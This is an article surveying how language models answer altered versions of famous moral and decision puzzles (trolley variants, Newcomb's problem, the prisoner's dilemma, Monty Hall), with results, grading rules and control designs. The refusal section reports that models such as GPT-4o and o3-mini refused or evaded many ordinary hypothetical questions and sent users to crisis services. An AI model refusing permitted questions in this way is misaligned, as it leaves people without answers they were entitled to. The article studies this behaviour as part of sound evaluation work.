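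In one case, a child needs a blood transfusion to survive, the parents refuse it on religious grounds, and the usual question is whether doctors may override them. When the case was altered so that the parents had already consented, many models still recommended overriding their refusal. In an altered version of the surgeon riddle, the researchers stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

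The two examples need different marking. The surgeon riddle has a factually correct answer, and "his mother" contradicts the text. In the transfusion case the parents now consent, so every moral view recommends treating the child. But a model that missed their consent would probably recommend the transfusion too, and a marker who checked only the recommendation would pass it, even if the model wrongly described the parents as refusing. A better question would be whether the hospital should go to court before treating the child, because the answer depends on the changed detail.

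The announcement says only that "some" and "many" models made errors, without giving counts, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate or rank the models. It does show that the error occurs in realistic professional cases as well as in altered trolley problems. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the team planned to test a wider range of clinical examples. The researchers compare the behaviour to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking, but the answers alone don't show that anything similar happens inside a model.

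Few medical cases have a correct answer as clear as the one consent provides. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026) observes that such dilemmas usually call for value judgments rather than yes-or-no factual answers. If a tester changed the child's age from six to fifteen, for example, clinicians could reasonably disagree about how much the child's wishes should count, so no verdict could be used as the correct answer.

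### Footbridge, loop and other famous variants

An obvious way to alter the lever case is to turn it into the footbridge case, where most people give a different verdict. If a model also moves from "pull" to "don't push", it may have worked out why pushing is worse, or it may have recalled a second standard answer, since the footbridge case is almost as famous as the lever case.

The loop case, which Thomson introduced in 1985, is less well known. The side track curves round and rejoins the main one, so the trolley would reach the five from the other side if the one person's body didn't stop it. That death is therefore necessary to save the five, as it is in the footbridge case. Thomson still thought the bystander may pull the lever, because a few more metres of track can't make a moral difference. Others disagree, so a marker can't treat either verdict as the correct answer, but can still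 look for a particular mistake. A reply that calls the death a mere side effect, without mentioning that the body has to stop the trolley, applies the argument for the lever case to a case designed to challenge that argument.

A tester can also alter a famous variant of the trolley problem, such as the footbridge case. Suppose a heavy sack of sand stands on the footbridge instead of a man, and pushing it onto the track would stop the trolley. Pushing the sack is right because nobody would die. A model that refuses because one may not use a person merely as a means has answered the usual footbridge case. The altered question has an answer that nobody could reasonably dispute, and the model has to read the text to find it.

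### Edits that add a disputed detail

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) gives two altered versions of the trolley problem that are still hard to decide. In one, the five people on the main track are near death, and the person on the side track is a young child. In the other, the five tied themselves to the track deliberately, while the one on the side track is there against their will. Someone who counts lives may still pull the lever in the second case, but someone who cares about responsibility may not.

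In these cases, the marker should check whether the answer uses the changed detail. A workable rule is to pass any answer that describes the detail correctly and explains what difference it makes or why it makes none, whichever verdict it reaches. For example, if the edit puts the five people's innocence in doubt, an answer that pulls the lever "to save five innocent people" fails because it ignores the change.

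Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 4 models*, on a company website that puts one question to several models, shows how this works with models from 2026. In its version, the five tied themselves down and the one person tripped onto the other track. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro left the lever alone, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 pulled it. GPT-5.4 argued that it had less of an obligation to rescue people from their own deliberate act by killing someone uninvolved. Gemini contrasted the five with the equally innocent victims of the classic problem. Claude granted that the one person had no say in the situation, but held that saving a net four lives mattered more. Grok mentioned the detail but set it aside with little argument beyond the number of lives. Its answer is the weakest of the four under this rule, and two markers might well disagree about it. A study that marks this way should use at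 least two markers and report how often they agree. The poll also has only one answer from each model, so it can't show how often any of them would use the detail.

A model may take an edit into account properly and still give the same verdict. In another of Opper's pages, *AI Roundtable Debate · 5 models*, the single person on the side track is the one who has to decide. Grok 4.1 Fast still pulled the lever, but its answer made points that are not part of the standard discussion of the lever. It described the lost life as its own, compared the act to the sacrifices of soldiers and firefighters, and added that such acts are praiseworthy but not obligatory.

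Conversely, an answer can reach a sensible verdict and still contain traces of the original. A separate Opper page, also called *AI Roundtable Debate · 5 models*, used a version with five people on one track and four on the other. One model correctly calculated that pulling the lever saves a net one life, but it also wrote, "One person still dies either way." Neither track holds a single person, so the phrase may be left over from the original, although it could be a clumsy way of saying that somebody will die whatever happens. A marker should record such a sentence as a possible trace, not a carry-over error, because the rest of the answer uses the right numbers.

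### Naming the case instead of describing it

Some tests of moral judgment name a famous case without describing it. Jan Pfeffer, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model with a thinking mode, gave the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem 99.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o, which has no such mode. Their prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for yes or no and the number of people who would die. Himmelreich repeated the test in March 2026 on four OpenAI models released between July 2024 and April 2025, and also tried other wordings. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, meaning pull or push, out of 100 runs for each wording.

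| Model | Lever: named, "Should I?" | Lever: described, "Should I?" | Lever: named, "Is it permissible?" | Footbridge: named, "Should I?" | Footbridge: described, "Should I?" | Footbridge: named, "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

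When the prompt only named the trolley problem, GPT-4o usually gave no verdict on pulling the lever. It answered yes in 14 runs and no in 17, discussed the problem without a verdict in 48, and refused to answer in 21. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training triggered by the words "Should I", since GPT-4o gave 99 clear yeses when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. But when the prompt described the problem, GPT-4o answered yes every time, even though that prompt also contained "Should I". So neither the name nor the request for advice explains the evasions on its own, and they appeared when the prompt combined the two. When the prompt still only named the problem but asked "Should you" instead of "Should I", GPT-4o rarely evaded the question, answering no 59 times and yes 38 times.

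The named version of the prompt doesn't mention a side track, five people or one person, so the model has to fill in the case itself. When GPT-4o replied "Yes, 1 person will die", it took the number from what it had learned about the original. Some of its replies asked which scenario the user meant, which is reasonable because people use "the trolley problem" for both the lever case and the whole family of cases. An answer to this prompt therefore depends on which version the model associates with the name, which verdict it usually gives for that version, and whether it will advise the user. Because the prompt gives no details, the answer can't show whether a model reads the details of a case.

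The prompt is still useful alongside an altered variant because it shows whether a model knows the original and which verdict it gives by default. If the model repeats the same numbers and arguments for the variant, it may be answering the original. Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models* used a similar prompt, asking six models from 2025 and 2026 only about the standard set-up ("you know the drill"). All six chose to pull the lever. Several argued against the distinction between killing and letting die, which the question hadn't raised, and Claude Opus 4.6 added that most ethicists and laypeople agree. However, the answer options stated that pulling kills one person and not pulling kills five, so the models didn't have to supply the numbers.

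Refusals can also obscure a model's verdict. When the prompt named the footbridge case, o3-mini refused in 86 of 100 runs, answered no in 12 and yes in two. A tester who discarded the refusals would calculate a yes rate of 14% and conclude that o3-mini opposes pushing. When Himmelreich described the case instead, o3-mini never refused and answered yes in 71 runs. In Pfeffer and his colleagues' data, o1-mini mistook the footbridge question for a real crisis 28 times and directed the user to mental-health services. Results should list refusals separately from both verdicts and from carry-over errors.

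Results can also change with the date of the test. With the same prompt and model version, GPT-4o answered yes to the named lever case in 30% of 1,000 runs on 5 March but in 14% of 100 runs on 14 March. Himmelreich suspects a change in the safety filters around the model, but didn't record the system information that might have confirmed it. A tester who runs the original cases one week and the altered ones the next could mistake such a change for an effect of the edit, so testers should run both in the same session.

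### Evidence that verdicts change with the facts

Models' recommendations differ between the lever case and the case of pushing a man, so they aren't only repeating the usual verdict on the lever case. When Himmelreich described both cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, always recommended pulling the lever and never recommended pushing the man. o3-mini recommended pulling the lever 100% of the time and pushing the man 71% of the time. For o3, the figures were 94% and 43%. Because both cases are famous, though, the models could be recalling the usual verdict on each.

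Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, used a wider range of cases, from a browser game called *Absurd Trolley Problems*. They put 27 scenes to 14 models from six companies, first without an ethical theory and then with instructions to follow one of nine outlooks, such as utilitarianism or loyalty to family. Every model pulled the lever in the original problem, and also when doing so would cost the decider their life savings, destroy the Mona Lisa or kill the decider. Other details did change the verdict. No model pulled the lever in a scene about a bribe, and when the person on the other track was the decider's mother, six of the 15 model versions in the chart of verdicts pulled it.

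The study's details are less reliable than this broad pattern. Its 3,780 answers amount to one for each combination of model, scene and outlook, so any single verdict may be due to chance. The paper also describes some scenes inconsistently. Saving a best friend leads to the death of one stranger in one place and five strangers in another. The models told to follow utilitarianism accept the bribe in 0% of cases according to the main text but in 41% according to the appendix. The models' training data may also have included discussions of these scenes, since the game is popular, with more than 15 million votes on its first scene.

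Ding and colleagues also checked by hand whether each explanation supported its verdict. When the prompt included no ethical theory, 8% of explanations argued for the opposite action. When it told models to follow duty-based ethics, 14% did, for instance by saying that one must never harm the innocent when the verdict was to pull the lever. A marker who reads only the verdict or only the explanation will misjudge such replies.

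The best evidence from less famous cases comes from Samway and colleagues, who wrote 640 short dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The dilemmas varied the number of people in each of two groups and their age, gender, fitness and social status. Each model had to choose which group to save. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the models' reasons into 16 kinds, eight based on outcomes (such as saving the most lives) and eight on duties (such as treating everyone equally). Every model used more duty-based reasons when the groups were the same size and more outcome-based reasons when one group was larger. The difference was greater in more capable models.

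Part of this shift follows from the list of reasons, because saving the most lives counts as an outcome-based reason and nobody can give it when the groups are equal. The result is still useful for testing whether models read the facts, since it means that they bring up the numbers when the numbers differ. The sorting was fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 0.82 against human labels (F1 accounts for both missed and wrongly added reasons, and a perfect score is 1). Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given after the verdict relied more on outcomes than reasons given before it did. A marker who wants to know whether a detail influenced the decision should therefore ask for the reasoning first.

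A changed verdict doesn't prove that the changed fact caused it. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, a replication of an earlier study of models' choices in driving dilemmas, found that just relabeling the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the models' choices. Swapping the labels between the two options also changed the results noticeably. In one of Himmelreich's tests, GPT-4o mini was inconsistent when the question was reversed. Asked whether it should *not* pull the lever, it chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" in 91 of 100 runs, although it had answered yes to pulling the lever every time in the ordinary version. A tester who changes a fact in a moral case should therefore also run the unchanged case with the labels swapped and with the question reversed. The fact made a difference only if changing it shifts the verdict more than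 those changes do.

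## Altering Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

The outcomes in Newcomb's problem, unlike those in a trolley problem, are amounts of money, so anyone can calculate what each choice pays on average. But people who agree on these averages still disagree about whether to choose the option with the higher one. Anyone who alters the problem therefore has to work out what each side would choose in the new version, and can grade models against an answer only if the sides agree on it.

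### Three decision theories

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects and treats everything the act can't influence as settled. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff given that choice. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

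Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares more recently proposed functional decision theory. An agent who follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and chooses the output that would give the best result if everything computing that function produced it. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has in effect computed the same function, so the agent takes one box.

Evidential and functional theorists agree about Newcomb's problem but can disagree about the "smoking lesion". In that story a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. A simple evidential theorist who likes smoking still abstains, because smoking would be a sign of having the gene. Causal and functional theorists smoke, since abstaining doesn't change anyone's genes. (Some defenders of the evidential theory argue that it also permits smoking.)

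### How accurate the predictor must be

Let T be the money in the open box, M the money that may be in the closed box, and p the probability that the predictor is right. Someone who takes one box gets M if the predictor was right, so the average payoff is pM. Someone who takes both always gets T, and also gets M if the predictor was wrong, so the average is T + (1 − p)M. Taking one box pays more on average when

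pM > T + (1 − p)M

2pM > T + M

p > 1/2 + T/(2M)

With the original sums, the formula gives the threshold of 0.5005 mentioned earlier. If M falls to $1,001, the threshold rises to about 0.9995. If M is $1,000 or less, no predictor is accurate enough, because even with a perfect one, the one-boxer gets no more than the open box contains. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which trains small learning programs on Newcomb's problem, reports a threshold of 0.55 for a large prize of 10, which matches the formula if the small prize is 1.

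The formula assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) shows that equal accuracy has to be arranged, for instance by making some predictions random. Suppose that 90% of people take one box and a predictor always predicts one box. It is right 90% of the time, but it puts the million in for everybody, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A careful prompt therefore specifies that the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both.

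A prompt also has to state the sums. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that the wording of the problem varies in the literature, and its own version mentions only a small sum, a large sum and a "highly accurate" predictor. That is enough to explain the philosophical dispute, but "highly accurate" could mean 99% or 99.99%, and with a $1,001 box the evidential theorist's answer differs between the two.

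### Seven models and a $1,001 box

In early 2026 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, tried this change on four American models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). The title of the post, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, refers to the models' answers to Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability. The writer first asked the models for their "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. The writer then asked whether the answer would change if the $1 million were replaced by $1,001.

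The idea for the follow-up came from Brian Tomasik, who had pointed out in a comment that the original stakes are lopsided. Taking one box earns about $999,000 more if one-boxers are right, while taking both earns only $1,000 more if two-boxers are right. Someone unsure which theory is right might take one box for that reason alone. With $1,001 in the closed box, the same person would have reason to take both.

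Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini stayed with one, though Gemini became much less confident. Qwen declined to answer when the writer had to start a new conversation. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time. It calculated an expected $990.99 from taking one box and $1,010.01 from taking both, and correctly found that the two are equal at an accuracy of 2001/2002. It went from 70% confidence in one-boxing to 95% confidence in two-boxing.

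Claude replied that its answer shouldn't change because "the logical structure is identical" and a one-boxer still wins, with $1,001 against $1,000. Those figures are right for a perfect predictor, but Claude described the predictor only as reliable. A reliable predictor could still fall short of the 99.95% accuracy needed for one-boxing to have the higher expected value. Claude also said that if it switched when the stakes were low, it would never have been a principled one-boxer and would only have been following expected-value calculations. This is a mistake, because an evidential decision theorist takes one box on the principle of maximizing expected value, and the same principle recommends taking both boxes here if the predictor is 99% accurate.

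Grok's answer is harder to defend. It made the same calculation as DeepSeek, about $990 for one box against $1,010 for two, and then chose one box anyway. The post's writer thought this more principled than DeepSeek's switch, but none of the three theories supports it. A causal theorist takes both boxes regardless of the amounts, an evidential theorist takes both because that pays more on average, and a functional theorist takes both because agents whose decision function outputs "one box" end up about $19 poorer on average. Most likely, Grok carried its answer over from the million-dollar version, though the post only summarizes its reply.

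The test has several weaknesses, most of which the writer concedes. Each model gave its answer in a single chat, and the stated confidences varied when the writer repeated a question. Two of the models were logged in to the writer's own account, where saved preferences could have influenced them, although anonymous chats gave about the same results. The follow-up question also announced the change, so the models only had to work out whether it mattered, whereas a model given an altered variant has to notice the change itself. The models had also just chosen one box in the same conversation and might have kept that answer for consistency. And because the question didn't give the predictor's accuracy, a model that assumed a perfect predictor could stay with one box without error.

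A tester can easily fix all of this by describing the whole problem in a new conversation, with $1,001 in the closed box and a stated accuracy of 99%, and running it many times alongside the original.

### Variants on which the theories agree

With the predictor's accuracy stated, all three theories support the same answer to the $1,001 variant, as they do for every variant in which the accuracy is below the threshold. Causal theorists take both boxes at any accuracy, and below the threshold followers of the other two theories do too. The simplest such variant has a predictor that tosses a coin, so taking one box pays $500,000 on average and taking both pays $501,000.

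| Version | One box, average | Both boxes, average | Choice under each theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 99% accurate | $990,000 | $11,000 | Causal: both. Evidential and functional: one |
| Predictor tosses a coin | $500,000 | $501,000 | All: both |
| 99% accurate, closed box holds $1,001 or nothing | $990.99 | $1,010.01 | All: both |
| Perfect predictor, closed box holds $900 or nothing | $900 | $1,000 | All: both |
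| Predictor is wrong 99% of the time | $10,000 | $991,000 | All: both |
| 99% accurate, open box holds a bill for $1,000 that the taker must pay | $990,000 | $9,000 | All: one |

The last row helps detect models that have learned to take both boxes whenever a Newcomb problem looks odd. A model has to read the text to get both that row and the coin-toss version right. A wrong answer costs only $1,000 out of half a million in the coin-toss version, so a model might reasonably answer that the choice hardly matters. With a predictor that is nearly always wrong, a wrong answer costs $981,000.

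Transparent doors make the Monty Hall problem trivial, but making the closed box transparent in Newcomb's problem creates a new dispute. If the agent can see the million, causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes. Functional decision theorists still take only the box with the million, reasoning that people who would take both hardly ever find it full. The altered problem therefore has no agreed answer to grade models against.

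Another edit lets the predictor fill the closed box after it has watched the agent choose. Under every decision theory, the agent should then take one box, because the choice causes the money to appear. Most models take one box in the original too, so a grader has to read the reasoning to tell whether a model noticed the change. A reply that discusses whether the money is "already there" is answering the original problem.

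A tester can also vary the predictor's accuracy in steps and see where a model's answer changes. With $1,000 in the open box and up to $2,000 in the closed one, taking only the closed box pays more on average once accuracy exceeds 75%. At 70% accuracy, one box pays an average of $1,400 and both pay $1,600, and at 80% these amounts are swapped. An agent who follows evidential or functional decision theory therefore takes both boxes at 70% and one at 80%, while a causal decision theorist always takes both. A model that takes one box at every accuracy, even when the predictor is no better than chance, is following none of these theories.

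Finally, the question can name a decision theory. "What would a causal decision theorist do here?" has a correct answer even when "What should you do?" doesn't. But this tests whether a model knows the theory and can apply it, which isn't quite the same as testing whether it notices an edit without being told what to look for.

### "Omega" and the source of the answer

In June 2025 another writer asked nine models "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" and published the results as *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*. All nine chose one box, although Mistral Small 3.1 first replied that it had no beliefs or preferences and chose only when told to. Like a prompt that only names the trolley problem, this question shows what the models take the original to be. OpenAI's o4-mini assumed "the usual framing" with a predictor more than 99% reliable, and Qwen3 mentioned the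 $1,000,000.

The unanimity is surprising if models repeat what academic philosophers think. In a 2020 survey, 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards two. Among specialists in decision theory, the figures were 20% and 73%. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, by contrast, 63% favoured one box and 7% two.

GPT-4o and Qwen3 called the predictor "Omega", a common name for it on LessWrong. Nozick didn't use the name in 1969, and the prompt didn't contain it. Readers of the test took this small clue as evidence that the models one-box at least partly because they learned from LessWrong's discussions.

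The word shows that the models had learned from text in that style, but not where the verdict came from. A model could pick up the name from a forum and the preference for one box from people who rated its replies, or it could judge the argument for one box to be stronger. A December 2024 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, which the early-2026 post describes, found that models with greater general ability were more likely to take one box. This could be because those models worked out the answer or because they had learned more text.

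The 2025 results also included evidence against the LessWrong explanation, because functional decision theory and its relatives came from LessWrong and none of the nine models mentioned the functional theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on the effects of training, reports that two leading newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred functional decision theory in 100 answers out of 100. Few academic philosophers defend the theory, so this result makes LessWrong's influence more plausible.

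If the prompt describes the predictor as "a machine" and the reply calls it "Omega", the model has recognised Newcomb's problem. This does not count as an error in marking, since the model may still have read the changed sums correctly. A reply that mentions losing the million when the closed box holds at most $1,001 does contain a carry-over error, because it uses the amount from the original problem.

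The 2025 test's writer also wondered whether what a model says it would do predicts what it does. *When to take one box, when to take two* raises the same concern about people. It argues that asking people about a hypothetical Newcomb problem gives unreliable estimates, and that a predictor would have to convince them the problem was real and watch them choose. Most tests of language models ask for an opinion, so their results describe what models say about the problem.

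### The prisoner's dilemma with its payoffs swapped

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the payoffs for cooperating and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Ong tested GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, both from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. In the standard version, both prisoners serve one year if both cooperate and three if both defect, and a lone defector goes free while the other serves five. In the swapped version, both serve one year if both defect and three if both cooperate, and a lone cooperator goes free while the other serves five. The prompt said that the game would be repeated and that less time in prison was better. Ong recorded the first move in 20 runs for each combination of model, wording and payoffs.

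The game was the same under both sets of payoffs, but with the names of the two actions swapped. A player who decides by the payoffs should therefore swap answers too. For example, someone who cooperates in the standard version to build trust should "defect" in the swapped one, because mutual defection now leads to one year each. If a model's answers depend only on the payoffs, its defection rates in the two versions should add up to about 1.

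Ong used three wordings. In the first, Ong told the model that it was playing an "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma". The second left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third described a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars, with Y replacing "defect".

| Wording | Model | Reasoning written first? | Defection, standard | Defection, swapped |
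|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | Both models | With or without | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Name left out | GPT-4o | Yes | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Name left out | GPT-4o | No | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Name left out | Mistral-Nemo | Yes | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Name left out | Mistral-Nemo | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Neutral, X and Y | GPT-4o | Yes | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Neutral, X and Y | GPT-4o | No | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Neutral, X and Y | Mistral-Nemo | Yes | 0.11 | 0.75 |
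| Neutral, X and Y | Mistral-Nemo | No | 0.00 | 0.90 |

When the prompt named the game, neither model ever defected, whichever payoffs the prompt gave. Both recommended the standard strategy for the original game, tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With neutral wording, each pair of rates adds up to between 0.86 and 1.05, roughly what a model that went by the payoffs would produce.

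Choosing "cooperate" in the swapped version is defensible, because in a single round it gives the shorter sentence whatever the other player does (three years instead of five, or none instead of one). But a model that reasoned this way should also have defected in the standard version, and the models almost never did. A grader can detect the error by comparing a model's answers to both versions or by reading its reasons, but not from its choice in the swapped version alone. For example, cooperating to encourage long-run cooperation is a mistake in the swapped game, where mutual cooperation means three years each in every round.

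With the prisoner's dilemma left unnamed, GPT-4o adapted to the swapped payoffs in 70% of runs when it answered at once, but in only 35% when it reasoned in writing first. Ong suggests that reasoning can strengthen a model's assumptions. In the example Ong prints, GPT-4o recognised the dilemma from the description and got the years for matching choices right, but it then wrote in its reasoning that a lone defector goes free, as in the original.

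The difference is 7 of 20 runs against 14 of 20, and a gap at least that wide would turn up about 6% of the time if reasoning had no effect. With neutral wording, GPT-4o improved from 70% to 100% with reasoning. Both results come from a 2024 model that wrote out a few steps when asked, so they don't show how a model trained to use a thinking mode would do.

The neutral prompt removed the prisoners, replaced years with dollars and dropped the loaded words "cooperate" and "defect" all at once, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. "Cooperate" may have mattered most, because it describes a friendly act, and a model might choose it for that reason even if the game was not in its training data. A tester could separate the effects by making the changes one at a time. The standard prompt also has "detects" instead of "defects" in one sentence, and the swapped prompt doesn't. The typo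 probably made no difference, but an extra space once changed a model's answer in Ullman's popcorn story.

A model can recognise the prisoner's dilemma even when the prompt leaves out its name. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never uses the name or mentions prison or crime in its prompts, to avoid bias from recognition. That is a sensible precaution, but GPT-4o identified the game in Ong's second wording. In the research note on Kimi, the prompt describes two stallholders at a fair who choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. Kimi K2.6 began its working by calling this a classic prisoner's dilemma, and later remarked that puzzles of this kind are often designed to elicit cooperation.

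### Payoffs that make the usual answer unprofitable

Swapping labels preserves the game's conflict between what is good for one player and what is good for both. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, on several well-known games from experimental economics. These included a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma without this conflict. In that version, cooperating pays more than defecting whatever the other player does, so the right choice is to cooperate in all ten rounds.

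In the original game, a player who cooperates to keep the other's goodwill has no reason to do so in the last round, because the other player can't retaliate afterwards. Textbooks teach this, and people defect more in the last round of real experiments. With the new payoffs, defecting in the last round only loses points, but three of the ten models with usable results did it anyway. They may have recalled the pattern from the original game, although small models also make simple mistakes.

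Bin Tareaf's most informative result comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so the second player gains by accepting any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find insulting. In the altered version, a player who rejects gets 40 points, and so scores higher by rejecting any offer below 40 and accepting any offer above it.

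At first the models proposed the splits themselves, and most never made an offer between 30 and 40, the range where following the payoffs and following the human habit lead to different choices. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the responding models fixed offers from 10 to 50, with twenty games at each. Of the twelve models, only a small version of DeepSeek's R1, the only one trained for reasoning, moved its limit to 40, the amount a responder got by rejecting. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 points less than it would have got by rejecting. Its limit was near a third of the total, about where people tend to set theirs in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

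Counting rejections couldn't have distinguished a model with the wrong limit from one with no limit. This is a good reason to use a series of offers, or a series of predictor accuracies for Newcomb's problem, instead of a single altered case. A series can also show partial adaptation, as when two models in the study raised their limits towards 40 without reaching it.

The study also found large effects from changes that should have had none. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, with the same words and payoffs, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. An instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 99 points. Tests of an altered dilemma need the same controls as tests of moral cases, including a run of the unaltered game with the actions in reverse order.

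### Playing against a copy

Replacing the other player in the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of the agent turns it into a version of Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same, and the payoffs in the research note on Kimi make the connection easy to see. Each player can give up one point so that the other gains two. If both cooperate, each gains one point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one cooperates, that player loses one point and the other gains two.

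If the copy makes the same choice with probability q, cooperating earns an average of q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1 points, and defecting earns q × 0 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 2q. Cooperating is better when q is above 0.75. The Newcomb formula gives the same threshold, 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, with T = 1 (the point saved by defecting) and M = 2 (the points the other player may give).

When the other player is a copy of the agent, the theories divide as before. The causal theorist defects, because the agent's choice doesn't affect what the copy does. The evidential and functional theorists cooperate if the copy is similar enough. Since the theories disagree, the marker should look at whether the reply takes the copy into account. A reply that gives only the textbook argument for defecting has answered the original dilemma. A reply to the original dilemma that assumes the other prisoner will think alike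 has added a detail that isn't in the text.

To get an answer key, the tester can again remove the link between the players. If the other player tosses a coin, q is 0.5, and defecting earns one point on average while cooperating earns zero. The prompt should add that the agent cares only about its own points and will play once. Otherwise, a model could cooperate for reasons such as generosity, which no decision theory forbids.

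Models that choose one box don't always cooperate with a copy of themselves. The report on the 2025 Newcomb test describes pilot results in which models cooperated less often than they one-boxed, but it gives no numbers. If that holds up, the models aren't applying one theory to both problems, and their unanimous answer to Newcomb's problem may owe more to its fame than to a theory.

Training can also shift a model's position. In the research note, Kimi K2.6 played the dilemma against copies of itself, and the training rewarded each attempt according to how much it earned compared with the others. Defectors always did at least as well as their group's average, so the training favoured defection. Afterwards Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. The designers chose this artificial setting to produce the effect easily, but a model's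 choice in a disputed case can evidently change between versions for reasons unrelated to how well it reads the question. A test that treats one disputed verdict as the correct answer could therefore record a change in attitude as a change in skill.

### A benchmark for reasoning about such problems

DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, separates questions that have objectively correct answers from questions about attitudes. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Epoch AI scores models only on the 407 questions with correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect model should score close to 100%, while guessing gives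 40%.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the scored questions correctly. If such a model fails the $1,001 variant, it probably still knows the relevant decision theory. But the high score can't show that it would pass. Most of the benchmark's questions are original, so they have no well-known answer to mislead a model, and a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options. An altered Newcomb problem tests whether the model uses what it knows when a famous answer is the obvious reply.

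## Control questions that separate recall from inability

A model that answers an altered variant wrongly may have recalled the original, or it may be unable to solve the new problem. Suppose a model is given a version of Newcomb's problem in which the closed box holds at most $1,001 and the predictor is 99% accurate, and it takes only that box. It may have repeated the usual answer to the original, or it may have miscalculated the expected values, as it would have in any setting. To tell these apart, a tester can add a *context-shifted control*, a question with the same logic and answer as the altered variant, told in a setting that doesn't resemble the original.

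### Four versions of one puzzle

A full test varies the wording and the meaning separately, which gives four versions of each puzzle. In the original Monty Hall problem, the contestant should switch doors. In Fraser's variant, the doors are transparent, so a contestant who sees the prize behind the chosen door should stay.

The other two versions use a new story. A diamond lies in one of three sealed crates. You choose a crate, and a guard who knows where the diamond is must then open an empty crate that you didn't choose. Should you swap your crate for the remaining one? This is a disguised original, and the answer is still yes. If the crates are glass and you can see the diamond in yours, the answer is no, and the question is a context-shifted control for the transparent doors.

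| Version | Wording | Meaning | Model that only recalls | Model that can reason but recalls when a text looks familiar | Model that always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept | Right | Right | Right |
| Altered variant | Kept | Changed | Old answer | Old answer | Right |
| Disguised original | Changed | Kept | Guesses | Right | Right |
| Context-shifted control | Changed | Changed | Guesses | Right | Right |

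A model that can only recall and one that can reason but doesn't do so here both give the old answer to the altered variant, but a control question can tell them apart. If a model passes the control and fails the variant, it can do the reasoning, and the variant's resemblance to the original probably caused the failure. The disguised original shows how much the model's success on the original depended on recognising it. Questions with numerical answers work better here, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

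Real models fall between these columns. Three containers and a guard who knows the secret may be enough for a capable model to recognise Monty Hall, so a right answer to a disguised original could come from recall or reasoning. A wrong answer to the disguised version after a right answer to the original is more informative. Ong's neutral wording of the prisoner's dilemma, which called the two actions X and Y, worked as a context-shifted control because the models mostly followed the payoffs once the familiar words were gone.

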